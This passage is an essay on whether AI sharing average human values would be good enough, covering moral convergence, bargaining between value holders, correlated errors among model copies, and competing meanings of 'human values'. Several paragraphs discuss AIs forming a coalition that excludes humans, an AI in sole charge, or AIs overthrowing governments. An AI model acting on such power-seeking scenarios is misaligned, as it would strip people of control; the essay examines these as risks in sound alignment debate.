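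They start by assuming that value grows in proportion to the resources a civilization uses well. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Filling the other galaxies wouldn't be enough to achieve most of that value either, because the best use of resources is probably far better than almost any other use.

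Suppose instead that value has a ceiling that even a modest civilization could come close to reaching. If good and bad things count separately, each with its own ceiling, a tiny proportion of bad things spread over billions of galaxies could cancel out most of the good. If they count together, a near-perfect future is fairly easy to reach, but a tiny shift in the balance of good and bad can turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find strange.

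On a fussy view, w is tiny for almost any other person, however kind, because a high w requires her to put nearly everything to exactly the right use. But a small fraction of an enormous good can still be a lot. In the better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse, a co-author of the essay warns that describing a future as a tiny fraction of the best makes it sound barren. Our own world with all pain and harm removed might also be a tiny fraction of the best.

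The claim that a future optimized for slightly different values would be worth little can mean that it would be far from the best or that it would be hardly worth having. A universe of paperclips would be both, but a future shaped by your neighbour might be far from the best and still worth having. In that case, you could accept everything Moorhouse and MacAskill say about narrow targets and still much prefer an AI that was reliably like your neighbour to one that wasn't.

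### Would people come to agree?

Differences of opinion between people would matter less if they would agree after enough thought. Yudkowsky defends something like this in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008). He imagines an argument about abortion between Bob, who thinks it is wrong, and Sally, who thinks it is right. Each believes that most people would come to agree with them if they knew the same facts and heard the same arguments. Bob and Sally are therefore appealing to a shared standard, and one of them may be mistaken about what it implies. Yudkowsky advises against telling another human that you have nothing to argue about and merely want different things, a response he would reserve for paperclip maximizers.

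He bases this on his belief that evolution gave people brains with the same basic design. A critic objected that treating everyone who doesn't fit that design as defective assumes the conclusion.

In *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a defender of convergence considers what he calls a relatively easy case, a Catholic and a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure. Their ideal futures are quite different, but he expects them to agree on reflection because he thinks Catholicism is false and the Catholic would give it up. Catholics will dispute that their religion is false. Even if it is, the example only covers disagreements that rest on a mistake, and two utilitarians who prefer different kinds of pleasure may disagree without either being mistaken.

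In the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought is more doubtful about convergence. People with different goals agree on the value of health and wealth today partly because these help with almost any goal. They also feel pressure to conform. After the American government pressed the Mormon Church to end polygamy, its president reported a divine revelation against the practice in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

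People haven't done much moral reflection so far either, so the similarity of their values now doesn't show how similar they would be after much more of it. If two people set off from the same spot in directions one degree apart, they will be 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. But if the ground all slopes down to the same valley, they may still meet at the bottom.

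Shared human biology might pull people toward the same values, but Forethought thinks this pull is far too weak to make them converge if there are no objective moral facts. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast number that nobody has yet had. Forethought compares this to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. Something stronger might be enough, such as moral arguments that would convince any intelligent being, but those arguments would convince AIs too. Forethought therefore finds the common view, that humans will converge and AIs won't, less plausible than either hardly anyone converging or humans and AIs broadly converging.

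This is a serious objection to relying on biology, but how serious depends on how exact the agreement has to be. If two people must choose the same best experience, the haystack is a fair comparison. If they only need to want people to go on living, in freedom and without much pain, then biology and upbringing could easily produce that much agreement.

A model that gives the same answers as people may also reflect differently. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are heavily "reflective", meaning that they depend on the workings of the mind that holds them as well as on facts about the world. His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". An AI that experiences nothing like effort might lack this concept, though it could still learn to predict what people find easy. One participant in the discussion asked whether two random people would have the same trouble with each other.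 Another replied that people should differ much less because their brains have roughly the same design. The first then asked how much difference is too much, and nobody offered a figure.

Researchers could partly test this by giving people and models the same arguments against opinions they had just stated, and checking whether they changed their minds in the same direction. The experiment would cover only the early stages of reflection, which matching survey answers don't cover at all.

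### Divided power and identical copies

People can live together without agreeing on their values. Carlsmith says our present way of life involves "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what others would do as superintelligent dictators. Shared moral norms help, but so do laws, incentives and limits on anyone's power. On this view, he says, aligning AI is largely about keeping power balanced and less about getting values right.

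When several groups have power, they can bargain, which can make a large difference in values almost harmless. Forethought imagines a case where most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other reachable galaxies, both get nearly everything they want.

People with similar values may have less to gain from bargaining. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but pray to different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Although a survey would place Annie and Bob close together, Annie can probably make a better deal with Claudia than with Bob, because no single activity counts as worship of both gods.

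These deals only work if each side has something to offer or can defend itself. Carlsmith notes that in Yudkowsky's picture, AIs with different values might make a deal among themselves that leaves out humans, who would be too weak to bargain. An AI in sole charge would not need to bargain with anyone, even if its values were as human as an ordinary person's.

A company can also run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same errors. Suppose people's judgments of how to trade one good against another vary around the right answer, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The average judgment of 1,000 people then has a standard deviation of about 0.003 (0.1/√1,000). If a model's error is 0.1, the average of 1,000 copies is still wrong by 0.1, so the copies together are much less accurate than a crowd even though each is about as accurate as a typical person. Models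 from different developers may have similar errors too, just as nearly all of Parikh's models named the same tree.

People's errors aren't independent either, though identical copies of a model are a more extreme case. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with practices such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and that these wrongs were often not obvious even to the victims. Averaging a thousand opinions in such a society would not have corrected a mistake that nearly everyone made.

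Copies of an AI might not always act together. A commenter on one of Carlsmith's essays pointed out that clever people could in principle unite and defeat everyone else, but don't, because they don't think of themselves as a group and have little to gain from it. This is a good reason to doubt that all AIs would form one side against humanity, but it is less reassuring about copies that have the same goals. Someone also replied that if the AIs weren't well aligned, the result might look much the same to us even without a coalition.

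### Is the average person a good standard?

Moorhouse and MacAskill list several moral views on which the present world is a catastrophe. On most religious views, most people follow the wrong faith or none. Opponents of abortion object to more than 70 million abortions a year, and people who care equally about everyone see millions of children die each year from easily preventable diseases. These views can't all be right, but anyone who holds one of them must think that most people are badly wrong about something important. That person would find little reassurance in a model whose answers are like the average human's, and would be alarmed if the model could make those answers permanent.

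The average also changes over time. The economist Robin Hanson uses this to criticize people who fear AI, and Carlsmith reconstructs his argument in an essay from the same series. These people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people, steal, overthrow governments and fill the future with things of no value. Hanson denies that AIs are worse in any of these ways, so he attributes the extra fear to hostility towards outsiders.

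He has two reasons. First, he expects AIs to be fairly like us, because developers will train them to fill human roles in the economy, where laws and incentives will constrain them. Second, he expects future humans to be quite unlike us. Values have changed a great deal over history, mostly because of competition, chance and new technology. He expects them to keep changing even without AI.

Carlsmith thinks the first reason needs more argument, because a system trained to do human jobs need not have human values, and laws may not restrain AIs that hold most of the hard power. He takes the second more seriously but thinks it supports a different conclusion. If our descendants' values would horrify us even after we fully understood them, and we care about the future, we have a reason to influence those values, not to worry less about AI. This conclusion makes him uneasy, because people who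 try to control what later generations value can do great harm.

Hanson often points out how strange our values would seem to the ancient Greeks. Carlsmith replies that we should ask whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection that they didn't determine our values, not whether we are glad, since almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. If we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent its abolition. This argument depends on people changing their minds for good reasons, and Hanson thinks values mostly don't change that way.

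Comparing models with today's survey respondents can't settle this dispute. A model could match their answers perfectly and still differ greatly from people in 2200, and it would be hard to say whether the model or the people had gone wrong.

### Which human values?

Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "human values". Barnett challenges an argument that he thinks lies behind many fears about AI. The argument is that humans broadly share something called human values, that an AI without them would be catastrophic, and that they are an extremely narrow target. He considers three possible meanings of the phrase and says the argument fails on each.

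| Meaning of "human values" | Barnett's objection |
|---|---|
| What individuals want for themselves, their families and their friends | People don't share these goals, since each person wants different things |
| The laws and norms that let people live together | The target isn't narrow, since even aliens might come up with rules against murder and theft |
| The customs and tastes of particular cultures | A change in these wouldn't be catastrophic |

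One critic accepted the second meaning but replied that an AI might not be inclined or forced to follow such rules, or might follow them only among those it counted as persons. People have never applied "do not murder" to animals, and almost every atrocity has involved a decision about who counts as a person. Barnett answered that AIs will learn from our writing and join a society whose law already treats humans as persons. He added that he was only denying that the target is extremely narrow, not claiming that AIs will hit it.

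On that limited point he seems right. But his list leaves out the meaning that matters most for Moorhouse and MacAskill, a person's considered view of how the whole future should go. It's not obvious that people share such a view, and it may be a very narrow target.

In another essay, Carlsmith separates two fears about AIs. One is that they will kill people, steal from them or overthrow their governments, and the other is that they will steer the future towards things we consider worthless. In theory, even a utilitarian with unlimited power has a reason to replace all existing people with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Most people would not do this, and Carlsmith thinks that is because they are nice, meaning that they give some weight to what others want even when they want something different. He also imagines law-abiding humans whose main hobby is making paperclips,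 which fill their garages and warehouses. A liberal society has no obvious reason to stop them. He stresses that he doesn't expect misaligned AIs to be like these hobbyists.

A commenter on Carlsmith's earlier essay makes a similar point about population growth. He argues that if merely adding people with different values were dangerous, each birth would make the rest of us worse off. But he doubts that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. Someone else replies that it depends on who is added, since a population made up mostly of people who would betray you whenever they would gain from it would be terrible.

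A person's idea of a perfect universe may therefore matter less than how they treat people who don't share it. Surveys are better suited to this question, because theft, violence and tolerance are familiar subjects. But respondents live under laws and among equals, while an AI that nobody could stop would do neither.
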